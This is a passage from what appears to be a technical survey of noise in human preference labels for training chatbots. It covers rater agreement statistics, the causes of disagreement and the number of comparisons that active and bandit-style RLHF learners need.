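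Agreement was similar for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) reports that the raters who produced the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A second group, which had not taken the screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time.

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues largely let crowdworkers decide what "helpful" meant. The crowdworkers chatted with a model and chose between two replies at each turn, and their choices formed the HH-RLHF dataset. On about 320 pairs from it, crowdworkers agreed with researchers only about 63% of the time. Bai and colleagues suspect that this sample was unusually hard, because their preference model also did several points worse on it than on the full test set.

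Agreement is not much higher among expert raters. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) describes 5,651 comparisons of research reports, each judged by three experts from a pool of 16. Pairs of experts agreed 71.4% of the time. Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.43 on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. It ranged from 0.35 for questions about the arts to 0.50 for questions about law.

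Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, report a much higher kappa of 0.89 for about 40,000 pairs and more than 6,400 raters, but they calculated it after removing much of the disagreement. (Their version of kappa penalises large disagreements more than small ones.) They collected three to five ratings per pair, kept the three that agreed most, and dropped the pair if even those were far apart. The same filtering gave 0.88 for an earlier dataset, HelpSteer2-Preference. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, kept every rating for HelpSteer2 and found 0.39. They inferred preferences from separate scores for the two answers, which may explain part of the difference. For MultiPref, with four raters on each of about 10,000 pairs, they found 0.27.

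### How often raters agree with themselves

If two raters disagree because their tastes differ, each should still give the same answer when asked again. There is much less evidence on whether raters do this, because most developers never ask the same person a question twice.

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared chatbot answers that did or did not use personal information about them. Ten participants came back after three days and repeated 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer as before 68% of the time. This is slightly lower than the agreement between different people in most of the studies above. However, the task was different, and a switch to "about the same" counted as a change.

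Self-consistency in ratings is similar. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two texts were, then saw some of the pairs again in reverse order after a long delay. They repeated their overall score in 16 of 24 cases. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) searched PRISM for cases where the same person had rated nearly identical exchanges. The two scores were at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale in 136 of 683 cases (20%).

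We can use both kinds of agreement to tell some causes of disagreement apart.

| Cause | Same rater, asked again | Other raters | Closest noise model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | Usually corrects it | Usually choose correctly | Bounded noise |
| Near-tie | Often switches | Split almost evenly | Tsybakov noise |
| Unclear instructions | Repeats the answer, if the reading stays the same | Split by how they read the instructions | Misspecification or arbitrary noise |
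| Different values | Repeats the answer | Split by what they value | Misspecification |
| Shared bias | Repeats the answer | Mostly make the same mistake | Arbitrary noise or misspecification |

### Slips are too rare to explain the disagreement

The similarity study included 48 pairs of identical texts to check raters' attention. Raters gave 46 of them the top score of 5 and the other two a 4. If raters also chose the wrong answer in about 4% of comparisons, two of them would agree on 92% of pairs, far more than anyone observes. But spotting identical texts is easier than comparing two long answers, and careless raters may be more common before developers remove them. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* discarded 151 of 972 judgements because of failed attention checks, incomplete answer pairs or other irregularities.

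Ghafouri and colleagues also looked for causes in the 44 cases they found in PRISM where someone had scored the same exchange twice, with scores at least 15 points apart. They attributed only four of these to misreading or confusion about the task. In 25 cases, the content gave no real basis for a preference. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In 14 cases, there were several reasonable ways to judge the answer. One rater scored a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then at 54. In the last case, the rater had a real but unsettled opinion.

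These shares depend heavily on how the groups are defined. Ghafouri and colleagues separated the two largest groups by content, so a conflict about a greeting would count as a missing preference even if the rater had clicked carelessly. They reply that inconsistency persists among people who pass attention checks. Whether a conflict about greetings comes from a missing preference or a careless click would hardly matter for a learner, because choosing the wrong greeting does little harm.

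Slips fit the bounded noise model if they are equally likely on every pair and independent of each other. All preference data may well contain a small, constant rate of slips, but something else must cause most of the disagreement.

### Raters disagree more on closely matched pairs

Many errors in human comparisons come from near-ties. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), six people compared 120 pairs of answers to 20 prompts, with "tie" as a third option. The analysis excluded one rater, who agreed with the others less than they agreed among themselves. Among the other five, 63% of disagreements were between a tie and a clear choice. When two raters both chose a side, they agreed well, with an average kappa of 0.68.

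Agreement also falls as the two answers get closer in quality. Researchers in the summarisation project agreed on about 80% of the easiest pairs, which compared a model's summary with one written by a person, and on about 65% of the hardest. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) found the same with experts who judged long answers. They agreed substantially more when comparing three clearly different systems than when comparing six, several of which were similar in quality.

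Raters can partly tell how close a pair is. In the three-day retest, people repeated 34 of the 46 choices they had called "much better" (74%), but only 17 of the 29 they had called "slightly better" (59%). With so few comparisons, this difference could be chance. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports a much larger audit of HelpSteer3, which tested whether strong preferences from some raters predict another rater's choice. Agreement was 3.65 percentage points higher for strong preferences than for weak ones (95% confidence interval about 3.0 to 4.3). The effect is real but small, probably in part because the most disputed pairs had already been removed from HelpSteer3.

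The best evidence for the Bradley–Terry curve comes from Bai and colleagues. They grouped pairs of answers by the difference between their preference model's scores, and checked how often the crowdworker had chosen the answer with the higher score. For helpfulness, the results followed the logistic curve closely, with choices less predictable when the scores were closer. As the chatbot improved, its answers became harder to tell apart. The preference model correctly predicted 74% of choices between answers from the earliest chatbot, 70% when developers had picked the best of several answers, and 67% for the latest versions.

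Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, reports an apparent exception. MultiPref has two expert and two crowd ratings for each pair of answers. Jha sorted the pairs by the difference in quality between the two models and compared the experts' majority label with the crowd's. The two labels differed on 48% of pairs from closely matched models and 51% of pairs from the most unequal ones. But the win rates of the six models span only about 20 percentage points, and the weaker model often writes the better answer. The difference between two models is therefore a poor guide to how close in quality a given pair of answers is.

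These errors fit Tsybakov noise better than bounded noise, since flip rates approach one half as the two answers get closer in quality. The number of labels active learning can save then depends on how common near-ties are, which is hard to measure because developers often remove them from the data. Bai and colleagues discarded every comparison in which the rater chose the weakest available preference, and Wang and colleagues trained their reward models without ties.

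### Order, fatigue and unreliable raters

The order of the two answers can affect the choice. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgement, found that some raters chose the option labelled A in 53% of comparisons and others in 70%. The share of comparisons they called ties also varied, from none to 26%. In MultiPref, by contrast, raters chose the second answer 1.78 times as often as the first. Position may explain this, or better models may have appeared second more often. In HelpSteer3, the average preference is almost exactly neutral between the two positions, but raters who favour opposite positions would also produce that average.

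Suppose one answer's reward is 0.2 higher than the other's, and a rater treats whichever answer comes first as if its reward were 0.5 higher. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this rater picks the better answer 67% of the time when it comes first and 43% of the time when it comes second. If the software shuffles the order for every question, the average is 54.7%, compared with 55.0% without the habit, so the habit adds only a little random error. But if the better answer always comes second, the flip rate is above one half, and the majority answer is likely to be wrong however many times the learner repeats the question.

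There is less evidence on fatigue. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists it among the things that influence preference labels and recommends regular audits for drift, but gives no measurements. Stiennon and colleagues checked for drift by including comparisons between the same two sources of summaries in most batches. The share of raters who preferred each source stayed roughly constant over the project. This rules out a large shared drift in standards, but not tiredness at the end of a shift.

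In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) compared how much the question, the rater and the occasion affect errors. Four people judged 500 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or neither. Two months later, they reviewed all four people's answers and explanations without knowing whose they were. The researchers first counted any departure from the consensus as an error. They estimate that a typical rater errs on 18% of typical questions. The rate rises to 32% when the question is one standard deviation harder than average, but only to 23% when the rater is one standard deviation less reliable, and to 22% when the occasion is one standard deviation less favourable.

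They then counted an answer as an error only if the rater later rejected it. By this standard, the question had almost no effect on the error rate, and the rater mattered most. A typical rater rejected about 7% of their own answers, and one who was a standard deviation worse rejected 21%. So raters often departed from the consensus on hard questions but later stood by their answers. With only four raters, the estimates of how much people differ are rough, and the raters judged meaning, not preference. Still, the study shows that the same answers can look like errors caused by hard questions or like stable differences between people, depending on what counts as an error.

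Raters can differ in reliability without violating bounded noise, as long as every rater is right more often than wrong on every pair. These differences are hard to predict. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the variation in people's consistency. Removing weak raters doesn't always help. Stiennon and colleagues' reward model did not improve when they left out the workers with the lowest agreement rates.

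### Instructions and values

Some disagreement disappears when the question is clearer. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers who judged answers by overall preference agreed 61.7% of the time. When they judged helpfulness and safety separately, agreement rose to 69.0% for helpfulness and 66.5% for safety. Under the single question, two raters could see the same merits in both answers and still disagree because they weighed safety differently. Written guidelines had a similar effect in *From Representational Harms to Quality-of-Service Harms* (2024), where people sorted a chatbot's answers into categories such as refusals and partial answers. Disagreement fell from about 8% to about 3% once the raters had guidelines, although they had also gained practice by then.

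Stiennon and colleagues found that agreement among researchers rose to about 95% when they discussed their choices. The discussions may have exposed mistakes, settled what the instructions meant, or let one person persuade another. *Methodological reflections for AI alignment research using human feedback* (2023) advises caution about this figure.

Zhang and colleagues tried to estimate how much each cause contributes. They looked for pairs on which raters preferred opposite answers, leaving out those where nobody had more than a slight preference. The remaining pairs made up 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2. Three of the researchers then read 50 of these pairs from each dataset and noted the likely causes, often more than one per pair.

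| Likely cause of opposite preferences | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Mistakes or nonsense in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual taste, not error. The table supports this for strong disagreements, but it gives little evidence about preference data as a whole, because the selection removed pairs with only weak preferences, which are the most likely to be near-ties. The researchers also guessed the causes from reading the answers. A pair that differs in length would be counted in the first row even if one of the raters had clicked the wrong button.

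Jha's comparison of experts and crowdworkers has a similar weakness, and does not show that the two groups want different things. On 2,885 MultiPref pairs, the two experts agreed with each other and so did the two crowdworkers, but the groups chose opposite winners on 9.2% of these pairs. If all four raters had the same standard and each independently erred 17% of the time, the groups would still choose opposite winners on about 8% of the pairs on which each group was unanimous.

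If values do differ, the effect on a learner depends on whom it asks. If it puts each question to a new, randomly chosen person, the answers are independent and the flip rate is the share of people in the minority. This can look like bounded noise even when no reward function fits the majority's preferences. Suppose three equally large groups rank answers A, B and C in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB. Two-thirds of people then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. Every flip rate is one third, well below one half, but no set of three rewards agrees with all three majorities. The correct rule is therefore outside the class, as in the cases where even consistent labels gave no exponential saving.

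### Biases that raters share

When most raters make the same mistake, they agree more often. Bai and colleagues told their crowdworkers that lying isn't helpful, yet the workers often preferred answers with web links that did not work. Similarly, on a question about US presidential elections, the preference model scored a confident answer with subtle errors much higher than an honest "I don't know". The model may have learned this from the raters, but a researcher had written the misleading answer, and the training data contained no answers like it.

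In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) measured raters' preference for flattery in three datasets. They used a language model to score how far each answer agreed with the user's claims, and its judgments matched those of humans about 92% of the time. When one answer agreed more with the user than the other, raters preferred it about 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote on answers. They preferred it about 52% of the time in Community Alignment, a dataset with raters from five countries.

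Much of this preference is reasonable, since many of the users' claims were true. For false claims about moral or personal matters, the more agreeable answer's win rate exceeded its loss rate by 23 percentage points in Chatbot Arena and by 3 points in HH-RLHF. In Community Alignment, it lost slightly more often than it won. Raters' tolerance of flattery therefore seems to depend on who they are and what they are asked to do. However, the more agreeable answer may also have been better in other ways, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of flattery.

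A preference for longer answers is harder to classify. Zhang and colleagues note that raters as a group often favour longer answers, while individuals frequently disagree about how much detail they want. This preference is an error only if the developer wants to reward accuracy or usefulness rather than predict what people choose.

Inconsistent raters can also err in the same direction. Ghafouri and colleagues examined PluriHarms, in which 100 people scored how harmful prompts were. The more consistent half gave scores 13 points higher on average, and removing the most inconsistent people reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The scale may explain part of this, because someone who scores almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

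In an extreme case, most labels contradict the intended goal. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) compared human choices with the programmed reward for a simulated robot hand handling a pen. The humans contradicted the reward in 60% of comparisons in one dataset and 55% in another. They may have misjudged the movements, or the programmed reward may not match what people see as success. Either way, the labels violate the assumption in both bounded and Tsybakov noise that the correct answer is the more likely one.

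### Where the data cannot tell the causes apart

Most datasets have too few ratings per pair to distinguish slips from near-ties. For example, the experts who judged research reports agreed 71.4% of the time. They would agree that often if each of them erred on 17% of all pairs, or if they guessed on 57% of pairs and never erred on the rest. With three raters and two possible answers, 57% of verdicts would be unanimous in either case. Four raters would begin to reveal the difference, because they would split two against two on 12% of pairs in the first case and 21% in the second.

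A good fit to the Bradley–Terry curve does not show whether each rater's choices vary or raters consistently disagree with one another. If 73% of crowdworkers choose the answer with the higher score, each of them may have a 73% chance of doing so, or 73% may always choose it and the rest never. Agreement in the HelpSteer3 audit is also ambiguous, because stronger agreement may mean a larger difference in reward or less noise in the judgement.

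Estimates of a dataset's total noise have this problem too. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of labels are wrong in HH-RLHF and 3.6% in HelpSteer, an earlier dataset in the HelpSteer series. If crowdworkers mislabeled 39% of pairs and researchers mislabeled none, the two groups would agree 61% of the time, close to the 63% that Bai and colleagues measured. But researchers also disagree with each other, so some of the labels counted as wrong probably reflect near-ties or differences in taste.

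More ratings per pair would help show whether experts err at the same rate on every pair or guess on some of them. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which introduced Community Alignment, reports 2,582 prompts with at least ten raters each. With ten ratings of each research report pair, the experts would split five against five on about 1.5% of pairs if each erred 17% of the time on every pair, and on 14% if they guessed on 57% of the pairs. An even split could still mean either that nobody has a clear preference or that two groups have opposite ones. To find out which, a developer has to ask the same people about the same pair again.

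## How many comparisons must a learner buy from raters who err?

Developers often report how often their raters agree, but the same agreement rate can go with very different label counts. Take 73%, the rate at which researchers agreed with each other about pairs of summaries. Suppose two raters judge a pair independently, and each picks the less popular answer with probability $\eta$. They agree with probability $(1-\eta)^2+\eta^2$, which equals $\frac12+\frac12(1-2\eta)^2$. Over a whole dataset, an agreement rate of $A$ therefore determines a single average:

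$$\text{average of }(1-2\eta)^2 \;=\; 2A-1 \;=\; 0.46.$$

Raters reach this average agreement of 73% if they have a flip rate of 16% on every pair, or if they are always right on 46% of the pairs and guess on the other 54%. The noise rate $\nu$ is 16% in the first case and 27% in the second, and any other pattern of flip rates below one half with the same average agreement gives a noise rate between the two. For example, Bradley–Terry raters also agree 73% of the time if the reward differences are spread evenly from 0 to 3.5, and their noise rate is 19%.

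For $d = 100$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and a class with a favourable star number, the formulas from the earlier sections give the following label counts, again with all constants set to one.

| How raters err | Noise rate | Active labels | Passive labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip rate of 16% on every pair | 16% | 1,000 | 15,000 |
| Bradley–Terry, reward differences from 0 to 3.5 | 19% | 10,000 | 100,000 |
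| Always right on 46% of pairs, almost evenly split on 54% | 27% | 73,000 | 270,000 |

The constant flip rate multiplies the 460 labels of the noiseless case by only about 2.2. In the last row, the $\nu^2/\varepsilon^2$ term applies and comes to 729 labels for each of the 100 dimensions.

The word "almost" matters in that row because the learner needs many labels when raters lean only slightly one way, as in the coin problem. If raters split exactly 50 to 50 on the unclear pairs, the learner loses nothing by guessing and needs no labels there. But if two candidate rules disagree on all the unclear pairs and raters lean towards one of them by 50.9 to 49.1, the wrong rule has an excess error of one percentage point, and a majority vote needs about 7,900 answers to identify the right one with 95% confidence. By contrast, with a constant flip rate of 16%, a noisy binary search finds a length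 threshold to within 0.01 in about 19 questions, plus a few to confirm it.

The lean raises the agreement rate by only about 0.01 percentage points, which is too little for any agreement survey of realistic size to detect.

### The price of one pair

We can put a price on a single pair with Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average of independent observations strays from its expected value. If raters prefer the better answer with probability $1/2+\gamma$, the majority of $n$ independent answers is wrong with probability at most $e^{-2n\gamma^2}$. For 95% confidence, this gives

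$$n \;=\; \frac{\ln 20}{2\gamma^2} \;\approx\; \frac{1.5}{\gamma^2}.$$

A pair on which raters split 84 to 16 takes at most 13 answers, and a pair on which they split 55 to 45 takes at most about 600. An exact calculation gives 5 and about 270.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, $\gamma$ is about a quarter of the reward difference when the two answers are close. A 55 to 45 split corresponds to a difference of 0.2. The number of answers needed is roughly 24 divided by the square of the difference, so it rises to 60,000 at a difference of 0.02 and to 240,000 at 0.01.

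The number of answers needed per pair grows slowly with the number of pairs the learner must get right at once. To get 1,000 pairs right with 95% probability overall, the learner can allow each pair an error probability of 0.005%. The 84 to 16 pairs then take 43 answers each and the 55 to 45 pairs take about 2,000 each, both a little over three times as many as before.

### Ordering every pair correctly

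Zhao and Jun ask how few labels a learner needs to identify the preferred answer in every pair of a fixed set, with probability at least $1-\delta$. They allow no tolerance $\varepsilon$, so a mistake on any pair counts as a failure, however close the two rewards are. The number of labels needed therefore depends on how small the reward differences are.

Their lower bound extends the coin argument to pairs that share features. Let $\theta^*$ be the true weights of the features, and let $\theta'$ be any other weights that reverse the preference on at least one pair. A learner that stops and declares an order must have collected enough evidence against every such $\theta'$. If a share $\lambda_i$ of its questions concerns pair $i$, the average evidence per question is $\sum_i \lambda_i\,\mathrm{KL}_i$, where $\mathrm{KL}_i$ is the divergence between the answers that $\theta^*$ and $\theta'$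 predict for that pair. The best division of questions makes the most stubborn alternative as easy to rule out as possible, so

$$\text{expected labels} \;\ge\; \ln\frac{1}{2.4\,\delta}\;\cdot\;\min_{\lambda}\,\max_{\theta'}\,\frac{1}{\sum_i \lambda_i\,\mathrm{KL}_i}.$$

With only one pair, a 55 to 45 split and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound is about 420 answers. A majority vote needs only 270, but that figure assumes the learner knows in advance how close the pair is. A learner that has to be reliable at any split needs more answers because it must also rule out a split of 49.99 to 50.01.

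The same problem has a second measure of difficulty, which is easier to work with:

$$\rho^* \;=\; \min_{\lambda}\,\max_{z}\,\frac{v_\lambda(z)}{(z^{\top}\theta^*)^2}.$$

Here $v_\lambda(z)/n$ is the approximate variance of the estimated reward difference for pair $z$ after $n$ questions. The learner can tell which answer is better once the standard error is well below the true difference. The number of questions this takes is proportional to the ratio of $v_\lambda(z)$ to the square of the true difference, so the pair with the largest ratio determines the total.

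Since $v_\lambda(z)$ depends on all the questions, a learner can sometimes settle a near-tie without asking about it. Suppose that length is the only feature, and that one pair has a reward difference of 0.1 because one answer is slightly longer. Another pair has ten times the difference in length, so its reward difference is 1. The ratio is about 400 if the learner asks only about the close pair, but about 5 for both pairs if it asks only about the other one. The raters' choices on that pair reveal the weight on length, which also determines which answer in the close pair has the higher reward.

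The learner can't use this shortcut when two answers differ a lot but their merits cancel, for example because one is more accurate and the other much clearer. For a pair with feature vector $z$ and reward difference $\Delta$, $\rho^*$ is at least $4\|z\|^2/\Delta^2$ however the learner divides its questions.

Zhao and Jun propose an algorithm that works in rounds. It starts with a warm-up that covers all the features, then chooses questions to narrow the estimates for the pairs whose order is still uncertain. After each round it drops every pair whose estimated difference exceeds the current margin of error, halves that margin and chooses new questions. At the end it repeats all the questions from these rounds and fits the final reward to the new answers, because the confidence intervals in the proof hold only for questions chosen in advance.

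The leading term of its label count is $\rho^*$ times logarithmic factors. If no reward difference exceeds $B$, this term matches the lower bound up to those factors and a constant that depends on $B$, which is about 3 for $B = 3$ and about 19 for $B = 5$.

The match covers only the leading term, and the other terms are very large. With 100 features, 1,000 pairs and $\delta = 0.05$, the warm-up alone needs about 250 million labels by the formula. The learner must also know in advance how lopsided the clearest pair is. In their simulations, Zhao and Jun use a warm-up of five labels per feature, which would be 500 here, so the guarantee no longer applies.

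### Where to stop asking

Many methods for choosing comparisons pick the pair whose estimated difference has the widest confidence interval. Zhao and Jun object that the width matters only if the interval contains zero. An estimated difference of $2 \pm 1.5$ already shows which answer is better, while $0.1 \pm 0.3$ does not. They propose a greedy rule that subtracts the absolute value of the estimate from the interval's half-width and picks the pair with the largest result, which here is the second.

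The comparison between a learner guided by widths and the greedy rule uses a set of $d$ pairs, each with its own feature. All but one of the pairs have a reward difference of 1, and the last has a small difference $\Delta$. The learner guided by widths asks about all pairs almost equally often, so it needs on the order of $d/\Delta^2$ labels. The greedy rule stops asking about a clear pair once its order is certain, so it needs on the order of $d+1/\Delta^2$. For 100 pairs and $\Delta = 0.1$, Hoeffding's inequality gives about 29 answers for each clear pair and 2,400 for the close one, or about 5,300 in total. If every pair got as many answers as the close one, the total would be 240,000.

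These results assume that the reward is a weighted sum of the given features and that raters follow the Bradley–Terry curve with independent errors. If the reward is not such a sum, inferring the order of a nearly tied pair from a clearer pair can give the wrong answer with high confidence. The set must also contain no exact ties, because the interval for a tied pair would keep containing zero and the algorithm would never stop.

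### Do near-ties need settling?

At $\Delta = 0.01$, the greedy learner would use 240,000 answers on the close pair and about 2,900 on the other 99 together. The same happens in less artificial sets. Suppose 1,000 pairs have reward differences spaced evenly up to 3.5, and the learner settles each separately with 95% confidence. By Hoeffding's inequality, this takes about 3.2 million answers, and 61% of them go to the closest pair. If the learner skips the 57 pairs with a difference below 0.2, it needs only about 36,000. Even if it gets all 57 wrong, its error rate rises by 0.3 percentage points.

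Zhao and Jun defend the stricter goal by arguing that a reward model should do more than identify the best answer. If a prompt has three answers, a model can identify the best one and still rank the other two in the wrong order. That is a good reason to test all pairs, but not a reason to count a pair with a difference of 0.01 as much as one with a difference of 1.

Sometimes the exact order does matter. Ren, Liu and Shroff (2019), in *On Sample Complexity Upper and Lower Bounds for Exact Ranking*, give the example of predicting an election, where a few votes can change the winner. They study a learner that ranks $n$ items by choosing which two to compare. Let $\gamma_i$ be the distance from an even split when item $i$ meets its closest rival. Under mild conditions, the learner needs on the order of

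$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{\gamma_i^2}\left(\ln\ln\frac{1}{\gamma_i}+\ln\frac{n}{\delta}\right)$$

comparisons, and knowing that the raters follow the Bradley–Terry model does not improve the order. The double logarithm is the price of not knowing the distances beforehand.

A learner needs far fewer comparisons if its ranking may put one item above another whenever raters prefer the first with probability at least $1/2-\varepsilon$. Known algorithms then need on the order of $(n/\varepsilon^2)\ln(n/\delta)$ comparisons. Suppose there are ten answers, with neighbours 0.2 apart in reward except for two that are only 0.01 apart. Leaving out logarithms and constants, an exact ranking takes about 323,000 comparisons, 320,000 of them because of those two answers. A ranking with tolerance $\varepsilon = 0.05$ takes 4,000. Ren and colleagues suggest running an exact and an approximate method in parallel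 and stopping when either finishes, so that the learner can use fewer comparisons when the gaps are large.

### Finding a good answer instead of a full order

A learner that only has to find good answers can ignore more near-ties. In research on this problem, known as duelling bandits, the learner chooses two options in each round and sees which one a rater prefers. Its regret is the total reward it loses by not choosing the best option every time.

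In *contextual* duelling bandits, the situation, such as the prompt, changes from round to round. For linear rewards with $d$ features, *Regret Minimization in Stochastic Contextual Dueling Bandits* (2020) proves that every algorithm has regret of at least order $\sqrt{dT}$ over $T$ rounds on some problem. Reducing the average regret per round to $\varepsilon$ on such a problem therefore takes at least order $d/\varepsilon^2$ rounds. The best general upper bounds that *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (2024) lists for linear rewards are of order $d\sqrt{T}$, or less if most comparisons are lopsided and so have little variance.

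The learner may ignore differences far below $\varepsilon$, but the worst case is still $1/\varepsilon^2$ answers. A difference of about $\varepsilon$ is just large enough to matter, and the learner needs about $1/\varepsilon^2$ answers from raters to detect it. In the hard problems, all the choices that matter have differences of this size. If only a few prompts do, as among the 1,000 evenly spaced pairs, the learner can manage with far fewer answers.

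In *Contextual Bandits and Imitation Learning via Preference-Based Active Queries* (Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues, 2023), the learner decides in each round whether to ask a question. The algorithm keeps all preference functions that fit the earlier answers reasonably well and asks only if they disagree about the best option. Up to logarithms and some other factors, its regret over $T$ rounds is at most $\min\{\sqrt T,\,d/\Delta\}$, and it asks at most $\min\{T,\,d^2/\Delta^2\}$ questions. Here $\Delta$ is the smallest gap between the best option and any other, and $d$ is the eluder dimension, which measures roughly how often a learner that has fitted all the earlier answers can still be wrong about a new one.

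A near-tie between the third- and fourth-best answers no longer increases the number of comparisons needed, but a near-tie for the best answer still does. For $d = 10$ and a gap of 0.1, the algorithm stops asking after about 10,000 questions. With a gap of 0.001, the bound allows it to ask about every one of a million prompts, even though the average loss per prompt is at most about 0.001 and more comparisons can therefore reduce it very little.

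Very lopsided comparisons quickly show which answer is better but reveal hardly anything about how much better, because the Bradley–Terry curve is nearly flat there. This slows a learner that needs the sizes of the rewards, for instance to weigh several steps of a task against each other. Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, prove a regret bound of order $\sqrt{\kappa d^3T}$ for such tasks, up to logarithms, where $1/\kappa$ is the slope of the curve at the largest possible difference. At a difference of 3, $\kappa$ is about 22, and at 5 it is about 150.

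The number of comparisons needed can also depend on how "best" is defined. If majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, no reward function fits them, but a developer can still rank options by Borda score, an option's average probability of beating the others. Wu, Jin and colleagues (2023) proved in *Borda Regret Minimization for Generalized Linear Dueling Bandits* that regret under this definition is at least of order $d^{2/3}T^{2/3}$ over $T$ rounds, so an average loss of $\varepsilon$ requires at least order $d^2/\varepsilon^3$ rounds.

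Comparing two leading options head-to-head gives little information about their Borda scores, so the learner has to compare them with weaker options, and every such comparison adds to its regret. After $n$ of these comparisons, its estimates of the scores are still off by about $1/\sqrt n$. Its total regret is therefore about $n + T/\sqrt n$, which is smallest when $n \approx T^{2/3}$. If only the final choice counts, and not performance while learning, on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons are enough for a fixed number of options.

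### A penalty for leaving the starting point

Developers measure a chatbot's departure from its earlier behaviour against a reference policy, which is normally the model before this stage of training. (A policy gives the probability of each answer to each prompt.) With the penalty for this departure, the objective is

$$\text{average reward} \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

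and a larger $\beta$ keeps the policy $\pi$ closer to the reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The best policy multiplies the reference probability of each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to add up to 1.

The penalty reduces the loss from misjudging which of two nearly tied answers is better. Suppose the reference policy gives each answer half the time, one is better by 0.01, and $\beta = 0.1$. The best policy gives the better answer 52.5% of the time. If the learner estimates the difference as $-0.01$, its policy gives the better answer 47.5% of the time, and the objective falls by 0.0005. Without the penalty, the learner would always give the worse answer and lose 0.01.

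If the true difference is $g$ and the estimate is $\hat g$, the loss is about $(\hat g-g)^2/(8\beta)$ for small errors. After $n$ comparisons of two close answers, the squared error of the estimate is about $4/n$, so the loss is about $1/(2\beta n)$. Reducing the loss to 0.01 takes about 50 comparisons at $\beta = 1$ and about 500 at $\beta = 0.1$. Without a penalty, it takes about 1,200 in the worst case, and the number grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$ instead of $1/\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the target loss.

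Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, proved that this is more than a feature of the two-answer case. For small enough $\varepsilon$ and $\beta < 1/4$, any algorithm that learns from Bradley–Terry comparisons needs on the order of

$$\min\left\{\frac{1}{\beta\varepsilon},\;\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2}\right\}$$

of them in the worst case, times a factor for the richness of the class of rewards. Their own algorithm reaches the $1/\varepsilon$ rate in two stages. It first collects comparisons of answers from the reference policy and fits a reward, then collects more on answers from the policy that this reward implies.

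The first stage takes on the order of $D^2/\beta^2$ comparisons, where $D^2$ measures how well the reference policy's answers cover the features. For linear rewards, $D^2$ is about $d$ at best. With $d = 100$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the first stage takes on the order of 10,000 comparisons, as many as $1/\varepsilon^2$ at $\varepsilon = 0.01$. The second stage adds only 1,000, so the faster rate becomes visible only at much higher accuracy. If rewards range up to $B$, both stages also carry a factor of $e^B$, which is about 150 for $B = 5$.

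The penalty can also make exploration unnecessary. Bandit algorithms normally favour options they have little data on, since they might otherwise never discover a good one. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) showed in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* that with a KL penalty the learner can use the policy that looks best so far and compare its answers with the reference policy's. For rewards between 0 and 1, the best policy never gives an answer more than $e^{1/\beta}$ times as often as the reference policy, so the reference policy keeps producing the answers that the best policy gives often.

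Their regret grows only as $\log T$, even for cyclic preferences. But the bound contains the same factor $e^{1/\beta}$, which is about 2.7 at $\beta = 1$ and 22,000 at $\beta = 0.1$.

All these faster rates count the penalty as part of the goal. Ji, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits*, note that the $1/\varepsilon^2$ lower bound still holds when performance means reward alone. Liu (2026), in *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, found the same in a setting where the learner knows the rewards but not the effects of its actions. There, the number of samples grows as $1/(\varepsilon\max\{\varepsilon,\beta\})$. A developer who uses the penalty only to reach the highest reward must set $\beta$ to about $\varepsilon$ or less, so the number of samples again grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$.

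Which rate applies therefore depends on why the penalty is there. The survey by Liu and colleagues describes it as protection against a policy that exploits weaknesses of an imperfect reward model. A developer with that worry may well accept the penalised optimum as the target, and can leave near-ties unsettled. But the label count is then low partly because the target is less demanding. In the two-answer example, the reference policy falls short of the penalised optimum by at most $g^2/(8\beta)$. If differences in reward never exceed 1 and $\beta = 12.5$, the learner can be within 0.01 of its target without any comparisons, by using the reference policy.

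## Do chosen comparisons beat random ones in experiments?

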